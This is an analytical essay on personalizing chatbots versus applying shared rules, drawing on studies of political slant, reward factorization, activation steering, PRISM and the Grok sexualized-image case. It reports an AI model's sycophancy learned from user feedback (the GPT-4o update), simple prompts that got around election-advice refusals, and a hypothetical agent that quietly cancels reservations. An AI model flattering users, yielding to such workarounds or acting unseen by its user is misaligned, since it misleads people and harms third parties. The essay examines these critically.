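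A difference in translation could produce the same result, so the researchers repeated the test with new machine translations. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a handful of statements, 12 held up, though the wording still affected the size of a shift and sometimes its direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a contrary study by Weeber and colleagues, which found very few differences across five Western European languages on 239 statements from voting advice websites. Together, these results seem to show that language can change a model's measured slant, but not that French speakers in general get a more left-wing chatbot than English speakers.

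Even a small difference of this kind is hard to correct, because the people affected don't know about it. Albert Hirschman, who wrote about divisible conflicts, also argued that dissatisfied customers can discipline a company by leaving or complaining. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that users cannot leave or complain over a difference they cannot see. A Spanish speaker who reads no English cannot compare the two versions. Researchers and regulators mostly test models in English, which may give companies more reason to be careful in English, although the study has no data on how companies divide their effort.

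### Providers with different politics

People who want a chatbot with a particular political outlook can also look for a company that offers one. According to Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, the most popular chatbots in 2025 tried to appear neutral, but others openly aimed to reflect their owners' views. These included Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, and Arya, created by the far-right platform Gab.

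Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reported that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The two models named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

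These figures are weaker evidence about ordinary use than they seem, because the researchers used the developer interface and the consumer versions of both chatbots declined to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh answered that simple prompts got around the refusals and produced largely similar recommendations. He was more worried about ordinary conversations about an election, where a model's choice of issues and sources could matter even without an explicit recommendation. Grok searched more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes and crime, while ChatGPT searched more often for their positions on healthcare and abortion.

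Parikh also reran 30 of the races without web search. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI's model chose the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. Grok's Republican lean seems to come largely from what it searches for and which sources it finds, which a company can change without retraining the model. Grok's interface added about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) to every request, and the researchers could not read or remove them.

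Choosing between providers gives people some control, but they have to take each chatbot as a package. A conservative programmer who prefers Grok's politics and OpenAI's coding tools has to give up one of them or pay for both. Switching is harder for people who use whatever chatbot their employer has bought. The groups in Conitzer and colleagues' proposal would shape their system through their own feedback, whereas Grok's users get a chatbot that its owner has shaped, whether or not they share his views.

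Conitzer and colleagues also warn that several AI systems may have to deal with one another and could come into conflict if their goals differ. This hardly matters for chatbots that only answer questions, but it could matter for AI agents that negotiate contracts or manage shared infrastructure on behalf of rival groups. They write that research on how AI systems can cooperate may help, but that it might be best to avoid building systems with competing goals. Personal settings don't remove this risk, since two users' agents can also come into conflict.

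### The case for one rule

A single rule for everyone spares an auditor from testing every combination of settings. Levy Yeyati and colleagues planned 3,720 requests to cover five models in three languages, but repeating them for every combination of ten on/off settings would have taken about 3.8 million. The auditor could test a sample, but might miss a single combination that leads a model to give dangerous medical advice.

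A single rule also gives people grounds to complain when a chatbot treats them differently from others. Suppose a man and a woman with the same job ask how large a raise to request, and the chatbot suggests a smaller one to the woman. If everyone is supposed to get the same answer, the difference is evidence of a fault, but if the chatbot adapts to each user, the company can say it was responding to her more cautious style, which she would find hard to disprove. Even Gârbacea grants that shared standards have value here.

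A shared rule can sometimes give more than one side's answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting methods that select several winners. The chatbot could choose three answers that together represent what people want and present them to everyone as typical views. This suits a question about tax policy better than the dispute over caveats, because people who want a short answer would have to read three answers.

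Deciding together can also include people who never use the chatbot. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consult everyone the system affects, and suggest choosing a representative group the way governments select citizens' assemblies. Personal settings give a say only to the person who controls them, not to someone who receives a threatening letter that the chatbot wrote.

The most fundamental argument for one rule is that some disputes are about more than how each person's own chatbot behaves. Bellamy contrasts a couple who prefer different drinks, one coffee and the other tea, with Antigone, who has to choose between obeying the king's law and being loyal to her family. The couple can each have their own drink. Many political disputes are more like Antigone's, because people disagree about what is right for everyone.

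Suppose one group believes that no chatbot should help anyone obtain an abortion, and another believes that each woman should decide for herself. A personal setting gives the second group what it wants. The first group gets only a chatbot that refuses to help its own members, who weren't going to ask for that help. Making the dispute a private choice therefore settles it in favor of the liberal side. Bellamy makes a similar point about liberal political theory, which is presented as impartial between rival values but often ends up "in, not above, the fray".

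Personal settings may still be the right answer. The liberal position may be correct, and a rule forbidding all chatbots to help would favor the first group just as clearly. But an advocate of personal settings has to defend the liberal position on its merits, and can't recommend the settings as a neutral way to avoid the argument.

Bellamy criticizes two other strategies that resemble personalization more closely than segregation does. "Trading" treats values as consumer preferences that people can satisfy in a market. He objects that a market ignores why people hold their values and puts a price on things that money can't measure. "Trimming" moves people's deepest differences out of public debate and into private life, but he doubts that people can separate their political interests from their deepest values. He also argues that a politics built around individual choice is bad for cultures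 that don't prize autonomy. A religious community may want its children to grow up with shared answers, which a setting that each child can switch off doesn't provide.

His own solution is negotiated compromise. The parties ask, in a particular case, what they owe to each claim involved. On abortion, for instance, they might agree on a chatbot that gives accurate medical and legal information, mentions the support available to women who continue a pregnancy, and doesn't urge either course. Neither side would get everything it wanted, but both could recognize some of their concerns in the result.

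Bellamy's compromises depend on a political system that disperses power so that no group can dominate. Chatbot companies have no elections or legislatures, and their users live under many different governments. Bellamy also criticizes leaving questions of principle to judges, because their isolation from politics makes them bad at assessing how a decision will affect society. That criticism seems to apply at least as strongly to the staff of a technology company.

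### Letting the public write the rules

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has tried letting members of the public decide together. The experiment built on a training method called constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, or constitution. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a model drafts an answer, critiques it against a principle from the list, and revises it, usually several times with different principles. Developers train the chatbot on the final versions. A model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its judgments replace human ones in training the reward model. Anthropic's researchers said they had put together their original constitution in a fairly ad hoc way.

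In Collective Constitutional AI, which began in 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's. They kept the principles that won broad agreement across different groups of voters, and Anthropic trained a model on them. That model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's own constitution, and it performed about as well on language and mathematics.

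The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on principles the public voted for. It was less useful for resolving disputes, because a process that keeps only widely accepted principles leaves out the ones people disagree about most. The voters were also all American, while people worldwide use chatbots. And Anthropic still chose the participants, the voting method and how to use the principles in training.

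Collective decisions also give people a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people who rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two of them give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer averages the ratings, an honest vote from the third person produces a 5, but a vote of 0 produces a 4, which is closer to what they want. The median would be 6 either way, so using it removes the incentive in this case, but no reasonable voting method removes it in every case. Users have less to gain from exaggerating in their personal settings, because those settings affect only their own chatbot.

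### Common bounds with personal settings

Advocates of personalization reply that people can have personal settings within common bounds. Gârbacea would also have independent auditors check personalized systems for discrimination and manipulation. She compares setting the bounds to making laws, which societies manage to do even though their members hold different values.

ChatGPT already works roughly like this, with personal settings and localized versions inside common limits. But those limits cover more than OpenAI's 2023 plan suggested. By 2026, OpenAI said that neither personalization nor localization could override ChatGPT's objective point of view. Users have more control over how ChatGPT talks about politics than over what it says, although many of the complaints that led to the 2023 plan were about what it said.

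The reply also includes the concession that people have to make some of the hardest choices together, including what to leave to individuals. Gârbacea's test of whether a behavior harms other people works well for bluntness and caveats, because nearly everyone agrees about whom they affect. It works badly for the abortion dispute, since people who believe a fetus is a person think abortion harms someone else, and their opponents deny it. Somebody has to answer that question before deciding whether the behavior belongs in a personal setting, and a company that answers it alone has taken a side in the dispute.

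## Whether models can give each user what they chose

In the example of 60 users who want blunt answers and 40 who want caveats, personal settings scored the full 100 because every chatbot behaved exactly as its user wished. To come close to that score, a real system has to know what each user wants and write answers that fit. It can fail at either step, and a user who gets the wrong kind of answer often can't tell which one failed.

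### Four ways to personalize a model

The simplest method is a written instruction. A user types "be blunt and leave out the caveats" into a settings page, and the software puts that sentence in front of every question. Memory works similarly. The software saves facts from earlier conversations, searches them when a new question arrives, and adds the ones that seem relevant. The model doesn't change, so one copy can serve everyone. But searching a user's history takes time, and only so much text fits in front of a question, as *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) points out.

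A model can also read an instruction without fully following it. According to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), developers train chatbots so heavily to be helpful and harmless assistants that they have trouble playing any other role. If a user asks a chatbot to play a six-year-old or a struggling student, it tends to slip back into articulate, knowledgeable answers.

A second method gives each user a part of the reward model. The usual reward model has one score per answer for everybody, while Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, let the scores differ between types of user. It helps to split user u's score for an answer y into a common part r(y) and a personal part p_u(y):

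s_u(y) = r(y) + p_u(y)

The usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), still gives the chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B, but d is now the difference between that user's own scores for the two answers, s_u(A) − s_u(B). Suppose A is blunt, B has caveats, and the common part of the score favors A by 0.5.

| User | Common difference | Personal difference | d | Chance of preferring the blunt answer |
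|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal part | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Likes caveats | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Likes bluntness | 0.5 | +1.0 | 1.5 | 82% |

If a developer pooled equal numbers of the last two kinds of user, blunt answers would win about 54% of the comparisons. A shared reward model would predict 54% for every user, which is badly wrong for both kinds.

Few people give enough feedback for a system to learn a whole scoring function from them alone. *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) therefore learn a few scoring functions from all users' data and only a few weights for each user. With k shared functions, the personal part becomes p_u(y) = w_1 f_1(y) + ... + w_k f_k(y), where the weights w are specific to the user. One function might measure bluntness and another length, although functions learned from data don't always have such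 clear meanings.

Users can also state the weights themselves. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which a user's stance on each feature runs from −1 to 1. If a user sets directness at 0.8 and length at −0.5, an answer rated 0.9 for directness and 0.2 for length scores 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.62, and a longer, vaguer one rated 0.3 and 0.9 scores −0.21. Negative weights are essential because a system with one shared function and only positive weights can't represent a user who dislikes what another user likes, as *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) shows. Guan and colleagues add that the same person may want professional answers to technical questions and sympathy in casual conversation, but most studies keep the weights fixed and so don't account for this.

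Developers can use these personal scores to train a model, or to choose among possible answers as the model writes. The second method avoids retraining but takes a lot of extra computing, according to *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

The third method trains a small adapter for each user and leaves the shared model unchanged. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A common kind of adapter replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. They take little storage, but the system still needs enough of the user's data to train them.

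The fourth method, activation steering, changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. Researchers feed the model pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and record the activations for each. The average difference between the activations for preferred and rejected answers gives a direction v. When the model writes a new answer, the software adds αv to the activations in some of the model's layers, where α sets the strength. To steer for one user, the software can mix several directions, such as one for profanity and one for threats, using that user's weights.

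### Where the bound enters

A bound limits which answers the system may consider at all. If P is the set of permitted answers, the system gives user u the answer in P with the highest personal score:

y* = argmax s_u(y), over all y in P

Suppose a user enjoys rudeness, and an insulting draft scores 2.0, a blunt one 1.2, and one with caveats 0.4. If P excludes insults, the user gets the blunt draft, even if his taste for rudeness raises the insulting draft's score to 20.

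A developer might instead subtract a penalty from the score of any insulting answer. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the insulting answer's score from 2.0 to 0.5, which is enough to prevent it for this user. But another user, for whom the insulting answer scores 3.0, would still get it, because its reduced score of 1.5 is higher than the alternative's 1.2. A penalty therefore fails to prevent insults for the users who want them most. Guan and colleagues put universal values first and optimize personal preferences only within them, which is closer to the strict version.

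The strict version is easy to write down, but another model or a rule has to judge whether each draft belongs in P, and it will make mistakes. The other methods don't produce a list of drafts to filter. Written instructions and activation steering change how the model writes, so developers have to train the bound into the model or check its answers afterwards.

### What people wanted in PRISM

Researchers who want to test personalization need to know what many different people want from a chatbot. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, rated how much they cared about features such as factual accuracy, and wrote instructions for an ideal AI. They then started conversations in which up to four models answered the opening message, rated each answer on a slider from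 "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their values, and two about something controversial. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. This supports the case for personalization, but the other 55% isn't all disagreement between people, because the models differed in quality as well as in manner, and one person may prefer different models for different questions.

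PRISM still matters because few datasets are comparable. *PEARL* (2026) calls it the only public dataset that combines lasting user identities, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate answers. But it has little data on each person. When *LoRe*'s researchers divided the more active participants into two groups of 643, they had fewer than four examples per person to learn from. *Drift* (2025) adds that participants' profiles may not match the preferences behind their ratings.

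*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, used PRISM to test activation steering. Diaconescu steered Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, along directions for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats. One method set each user's weights by how strongly the user disliked answers that an automatic rater had scored high on these features, and another fitted a preference model to the user's choices. Diaconescu then checked, on 197 records, whether steering raised the probability of the user's preferred answer more than that of the rejected one.

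| Steering | Records where the preferred answer gained more |
|---|---|
| Weights from the user's dislikes | 59.9% |
| Weights fitted to the user's choices | 55.3% |
| One direction for everybody | 54.3% |
| Chance | 50% |

The standard error is about 3.6 points, so 59.9% is probably better than chance. Its 5.6-point lead over the shared direction is within sampling error, as Diaconescu says. The comparison also slightly favors the personal method, because 59.9% comes from the steering strength at which this measure peaked. In addition, the preference model was fitted to PRISM's complete history of choices, which apparently included the ones in the test.

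Shared steering did better when measured on the text the model produced. At its best strength, it cut by 31% the gap in toxicity between the model's answers and the answers people preferred, a larger reduction than either personal method achieved. When the steering was too strong, the model's writing broke down into repetitive loops. The thesis gives good evidence that steering can change a model's behavior, but almost none that personal weights improve on shared ones.

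### Predicting a headline

The gains of 15 to 30% that Gârbacea cites come from a different kind of test. LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a widely used benchmark, measures how well a model can predict more of a person's writing or behavior from a sample of it. Its tasks, as described in *Less Is Personal* (2026), include choosing citations, tagging movies, predicting product ratings from one to five stars, writing headlines, titling academic papers, and paraphrasing tweets. Researchers score the writing tasks by how many words the model's text shares with what the person wrote.

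*Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) trained a search component to pick the most useful items from each person's history. It beat the best earlier results on six of LaMP's seven tasks, with an average gain of 5.5% across all seven. Because that gain is over earlier methods, it doesn't show how much personal information helps. *LongLaMP* (2024), which covers longer texts, found average gains of 30% on one measure of word overlap and 47.5% on another. The 30% matches the upper end of the range Gârbacea cites.

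But both benchmarks measure how well a model imitates someone, which is often not what the person wants. A journalist who writes dull headlines may turn to a chatbot for better ones, but LaMP would give a higher score to a dull one in her own words. The gains are also relative, so a 30% gain could mean that the overlap rose from 10 words in 100 to 13, which would still leave the two texts with little in common. LaMP shows that a person's history contains usable information about their habits, but this has little bearing on whether a user who asks for conservative answers on immigration will get them.

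### Style is easier than values

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that question by separating values from style. It combined 18 sets of values, taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 imaginary users. Each user's profile listed about 200 statements about their values, such as how important God is in their life, and four about style, such as whether they like short answers. Six models were each given a profile and two answers to the same question, and had to pick the answer the user would prefer.

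The best model was right about 75% of the time with a full profile, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers removed everything irrelevant to the question, accuracy rose above 99%, partly because they had kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly from the relevant statements. The drop to 75% still shows that the models had trouble finding the few statements that mattered among about 200. Two sentences written for the subject at hand may therefore serve a user better than a long memory.

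The models also put style ahead of values. For example, a model might have to give a religious user who likes short answers either a long answer that fits her faith or a short one that doesn't. When the profile didn't specify which mattered more, the models followed the style preference about 33 percentage points more often than the values. Telling them to put values first improved the results, so this tendency can be changed.

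The test had models judge answers, and writing a suitable answer may be easier or harder than recognizing one. Four of the six models were small open models, and two were GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer and larger models probably do better, so the order of difficulty matters more here than the exact scores. If models handle style more easily, personalization works best for disputes like the one over caveats and worst for disputes over religion and politics.

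Models can adjust the values in their own writing too. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, used only instructions to move the answers of a variant of Wizard-Vicuna, an open model, toward chosen values. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested several models on 32 values, instructing them to value or reject each one, either slightly or strongly. It measured the shift by scoring how strongly an answer expressed the value and subtracting the score of the model's ordinary answer. Some models shifted a lot, but Claude 4 and Microsoft's Phi-4 shifted little, especially when the instruction was to reject a value.

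A weak response of this kind can be intentional. For example, a developer may have trained a chatbot to refuse when a user tells it to reject the value of caring for others. Users can't easily tell whether a model is unable to follow an instruction or has reached a limit its developer set. Developers could tell them which has happened, but a steerability score doesn't distinguish the two.

### Who gets a worse share

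Dividing a choice is less attractive if some people's settings work much better than others'. New users are at a disadvantage wherever the system learns from behavior, because it has no data on them and has to start them at the default. *LoRe* tested this on PRISM by leaving half of the users out of training. An earlier method, used for comparison, did well on the users it had trained on and much worse on the others. *LoRe*'s accuracy on new users rose steadily as those users gave more examples.

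A few examples may not be enough to tell people apart. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tested a method for recovering users' preferences on artificial users whose preferences were already known. The method did far better than chance but still matched about half of the users to somebody else's preferences, which would give them the wrong settings. Written instructions largely avoid this problem, since a new user can write them on the first day.

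Speakers of smaller languages are missing from most of this evidence. PRISM recruited only English speakers, and Ghate and colleagues used English prompts. Community Alignment, another dataset they mention, includes several languages but doesn't vary values and style separately, so it can't show which of the two a model gets wrong. Models can be expected to do worse in smaller languages, though how much worse is still unknown. An instruction helps only as far as the model understands it, and models usually have much less text to learn from in Estonian than in English.

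More computing won't help methods with shared scoring functions serve people with unusual values, because those functions are learned from other users. If nobody else in the data cares whether a recipe follows Jain dietary rules, no function will measure it, and no choice of weights can express that preference. Xie and colleagues recommend grouping similar users when each has given little feedback, which helps people who resemble many others. In the Delft study, users whose preferences were weak or partly canceled out got almost no steering.

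Models can serve people less well even when their values are common. Without a profile, the models in the EVALUESTEER test mostly favored secular answers, for example on the importance of God and on national pride. But about 54% of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents the researchers classified had traditional values. With a profile, the models were only 1 to 2% more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones. Personalization therefore seems to remove much of the disadvantage for people who tell the system what they believe, but those who don't still get the secular default.

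### When the system guesses

Many people will never write an instruction, so the system has to guess what they want. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, trained a model on 1.3 million examples, most of them built from Reddit posts. The model was then given information about a user and two replies to a post, and had to pick the reply that suited the user. It was right 91% of the time when it had a written description of the user, but about 60% when it had only the user's past posts or choices, and ordinary open models did no better than chance.

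The 91% is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic result. The researchers had another model write each description by comparing the two replies in the test, so the description hinted at the answer. Real users describe themselves without knowing what they will ask next. The 60% is more informative. In the example of the 100 users, a system that guesses each person's setting correctly 60% of the time gives blunt answers to 36 of the 60 people who want them and caveats to 24 of the 40 who want those. That satisfies 60 people, the same number as a blunt chatbot for everyone. For a 60/40 split, guessing does better than a single setting only if it is right more than 60% of the time. For a 90/10 split, it must be right more than 90% of the time, unless the system departs from the majority's choice only when it has strong evidence about a user.

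Even when a model correctly guesses what a user prefers, the user has not quite chosen it. In PRISM, the features participants called important in a survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. Neither set of responses is obviously the true one, since someone may say she values accuracy because it sounds respectable, or may pick a charming answer without noticing that it is wrong. PRISM suggests that the conversation or the design of the task may explain part of the difference. It also warns that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, as when users want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them.

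Sycophancy is the clearest case of such a misreading. Suppose a man asks about his business plan, and a frank answer is worth 1.0 to him while a flattering one is worth 0.3. He enjoys the praise, which adds 1.2 to his rating of the flattering answer and brings it to 1.5. With that 0.5 advantage, he picks the flattering answer 62% of the time, though he will probably say he wanted the truth if the business fails. A system that learns from his picks will raise the personal part of the score for flattering answers, because the formula doesn't separate advice that helped him from advice he enjoyed.

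Feedback from ordinary users has already helped push a model toward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Outsiders noticed the problem quickly because everyone had the same update. It would be much harder to see if each chatbot learned to flatter its own user in the way that user likes best.

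A user whose chatbot grew flattering because he clicked on a thumbs-up did not choose flattery. He would have chosen it, wisely or not, if he had asked for praise. Nor does a user choose the political answers he gets when a chatbot adjusts them to its guesses about him. A guess could become something closer to a choice if the system showed it to him and let him correct it. One of the two methods that Li and colleagues tested would make this easy, because it writes a short description of the user from its guesses and bases its answers on that. When the researchers replaced the guesses with the correct preferences, accuracy rose from 71% to 91%. Those preferences again came from the replies in the test, so a user's own corrections would help less, but the result suggests that the model was worse at working out what people wanted than at acting on it.

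### A test that could settle it

A trial with real users could settle most of this. Participants would describe how they want a chatbot to behave, including its style and how it handles a subject on which participants disagree. For a few weeks, each would get answers under their own setting, another participant's setting, and a good default setting, without knowing which was which. They would compare the answers right away, and again after seeing how the advice turned out.

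The comparison with another participant's setting directly tests envy-freeness, the condition that nobody prefers someone else's share. If people liked a stranger's setting as much as their own, the settings would not be personal in any useful sense, even if people preferred both to the default. The comparison with the default would show whether personalization is worth the effort. The later ratings would reveal flattery, since people should rate a sycophantic setting highly at first and lower in hindsight.

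Such a trial would have to be much larger than the Delft study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 54.3% and 59.9%, researchers would need about 1,200 records for each method if they tested the methods on separate records. They would also need a way to interpret failures. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* explains that when a method finds no personal preferences in real data, either people hardly differ or the method missed the differences. Adding artificial users with known preferences helps researchers tell which is true, but only for preferences like those they gave the artificial users.

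Personal settings could work for most English speakers but fail for Estonians or devout believers, and the average result could still look excellent. The researchers would therefore have to publish the results for each group, including the one for which the settings worked worst.

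## Effects on people who did not choose the setting

Personal settings could suit every user and still leave other people worse off, such as a tenant who receives a threatening letter that her landlord's chatbot wrote, or a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered with AI. A trial with real users would miss these effects because it would measure only what those users think of their own chatbots.

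### Aligned with the user or with society

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of AI alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

A system can be aligned with its operator but not with society if it has external effects. Korinek and Balwit count an effect as external if it reaches people who have not agreed to it and whom the beneficiary does not compensate. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network so that people spend more time there. It works, but it also makes users more politically polarized. If Mark finds out and carries on, the system is aligned with him but not with society. If he is dismayed, the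 system is not aligned with him either, because he gave it too narrow a goal.

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, though they note that these could be different parties. They usually are with a chatbot, which a company builds and a user directs within the company's limits. Personalization improves direct alignment for one user at a time. It doesn't by itself help people outside the conversation, and it may harm them, because a model that follows instructions more reliably also carries out harmful requests more reliably.

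A socially aligned system can still have external effects. Korinek and Balwit think a system that creates a lot of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. Some external effects are benefits, as when a research tool leads to discoveries worth far more to the public than to its developer.

### What a small cost does to the total

In the example of 60 users who want blunt answers (setting A) and 40 who want caveats (setting B), personal settings scored 100 and a blunt chatbot for everyone scored 60. That assumed that no one's setting affected anyone else. Suppose instead that each of the 40 B settings costs each of the 60 A users an amount c. There are 40 × 60 = 2,400 of these costs, so the total under personal settings becomes

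W = 100 − 2,400c

| c | Value to each A user | Value to each B user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 0.8 | 1 | 88 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 1 | 76 |
| 1/60 (about 0.017) | 0.33 | 1 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 52 |

If c is positive, personalization is no longer a Pareto improvement over the blunt rule, because the A users each had 1 under that rule and now have less. The total stays above 60 until c reaches 1/60. Beyond that point, a blunt chatbot for everyone gives a higher total.

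At c = 1/60, a single B setting harms an A user by less than 2% of what his own setting is worth to him, which he would hardly notice, but the harm from all 40 together is two-thirds of that worth. People who switch to B have no selfish reason to hold back, since each gains 1 and the whole harm of 60c falls on others.

A setting that affects k people besides the user does more harm than good when c, the harm to each of them as a fraction of the user's benefit, exceeds 1/k. If it affects only the user's husband, the harm to him must exceed the benefit to her. If it affects 60,000 people, harming each by just over 1/60,000 of her benefit is enough. The threshold depends on how many people one setting affects, which may be very few even if the chatbot has a billion users.

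Private choice can also lead too few people to choose a setting that benefits others. Suppose caveats make users check health claims before forwarding them, so each person who uses B benefits each of the other 99 people by 0.02. An A user who switched to B would lose 1 and give the others a total of 1.98, but he has no reason to switch unless he cares about them.

### What the total leaves out

Korinek and Balwit call the equally weighted sum of everyone's welfare a utilitarian social welfare function. It treats a small harm to many people the same as a severe harm to one if the total loss is equal. At c = 0.005, the 60 A users lose 0.2 each, or 12 altogether. If one of them lost 12 and the other 59 lost nothing, the total would still be 88.

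Another function they describe, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on how the worst-off person fares. Under the blunt rule, the B users are worst off, at 0. If personal settings leave each A user 0.2 worse off, the lowest value is 0.8, an improvement. If the whole loss falls on one person, that person ends up at −11, and personal settings look much worse than the blunt rule.

Neither function accounts for consent. Two women may appear in identical swimsuit pictures, although one ordered hers and a stranger ordered the other's. The total differs only if the second woman minds, so it includes no harm to her if she never finds out. It also counts the stranger's enjoyment as a benefit, and with enough viewers, their combined enjoyment could outweigh her distress. Korinek and Balwit warn that welfare functions of this kind may miss duties that people consider important. A developer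 could subtract a penalty for each violation, but it is hard to say how large the penalty should be.

A right rules out trading harm to one person against other people's enjoyment. Korinek and Balwit see rights as a way for a society to settle the points on which its members broadly agree while leaving people free on the rest. A right over intimate pictures of oneself protects the second woman without anyone having to calculate how much the viewers enjoyed the pictures.

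### How far an output reaches

The harm an AI system's output causes depends on how many people it reaches and how badly it affects them, so sorting outputs by reach is useful.

| Output | Other people it affects | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Those who live with the user's decisions, such as family | Try to persuade the user |
| Text sent to others | The recipients, sometimes thousands of them | Ignore it, once they have seen it |
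| Images of real people | The person shown | Often nothing until the image has spread |
| Actions by an AI agent | The other party, and anyone who wants the same thing | Complain, if they can tell who was responsible |

The same setting can affect different people depending on how it is used. Bluntness about a used car affects the user who is buying it, but bluntness in a dismissal letter mostly affects the employee. A developer therefore can't label a setting private for every use, and the software often can't detect what a user will do with an answer.

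Users can check a letter written by an AI before sending it, but they may not see everything an agent does when it carries out tasks on their behalf. An agent told to be persistent about getting a dinner reservation might book five restaurants and cancel four of them an hour beforehand without the user ever finding out. Other diners who wanted those tables would miss out. Korinek and Balwit argue that as AI systems take over more decisions, society should impose norms on the systems themselves as well as on their operators.

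When an output takes less labor to produce, it can also affect more people. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When surveillance took a lot of labor, governments watched only their most important targets, and a law against watching everyone would have been redundant. AI made mass surveillance possible with little labor, so such laws became necessary. Fake nude pictures went through a similar change.

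### The images Grok made

Elon Musk's company xAI owns the social network X and makes the chatbot Grok, which has an account there. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and the account would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress women and children, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then through January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

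The newspaper had AI models examine 525,000 of these images, and its staff checked a selection by hand. It estimated conservatively that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that Grok had made about three million sexualized images of men, women or children in 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which the group extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

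The estimate of 3 million sexualized images is not a count of victims. The group's definition included people in swimwear, and the estimate did not separate altered photographs from pictures that Grok made from a written description alone, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Newswav reported that the group also could not tell whether the people shown had consented. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, gives a better idea of how people were using the tool. In its sample, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to somebody else's post, and 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, most of them women. Conger and colleagues reported that one woman who found a sexualized picture of herself wrote to Grok, "I didn't give you my permission".

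These users got pictures from Grok by asking in a sentence, without any elaborate personalization and without having to get around a safeguard. The case shows what can happen when a company lets users decide what its AI produces and sets almost no limits to protect the people pictured. It provides little evidence about personal settings for style.

X made two main changes. On January 8, it restricted image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics objected that this "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that the editing limit applied to all users, including subscribers, and that X was also blocking some image generation by location. The Associated Press's *X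 says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reported that the editing limit applied only where such pictures are illegal.

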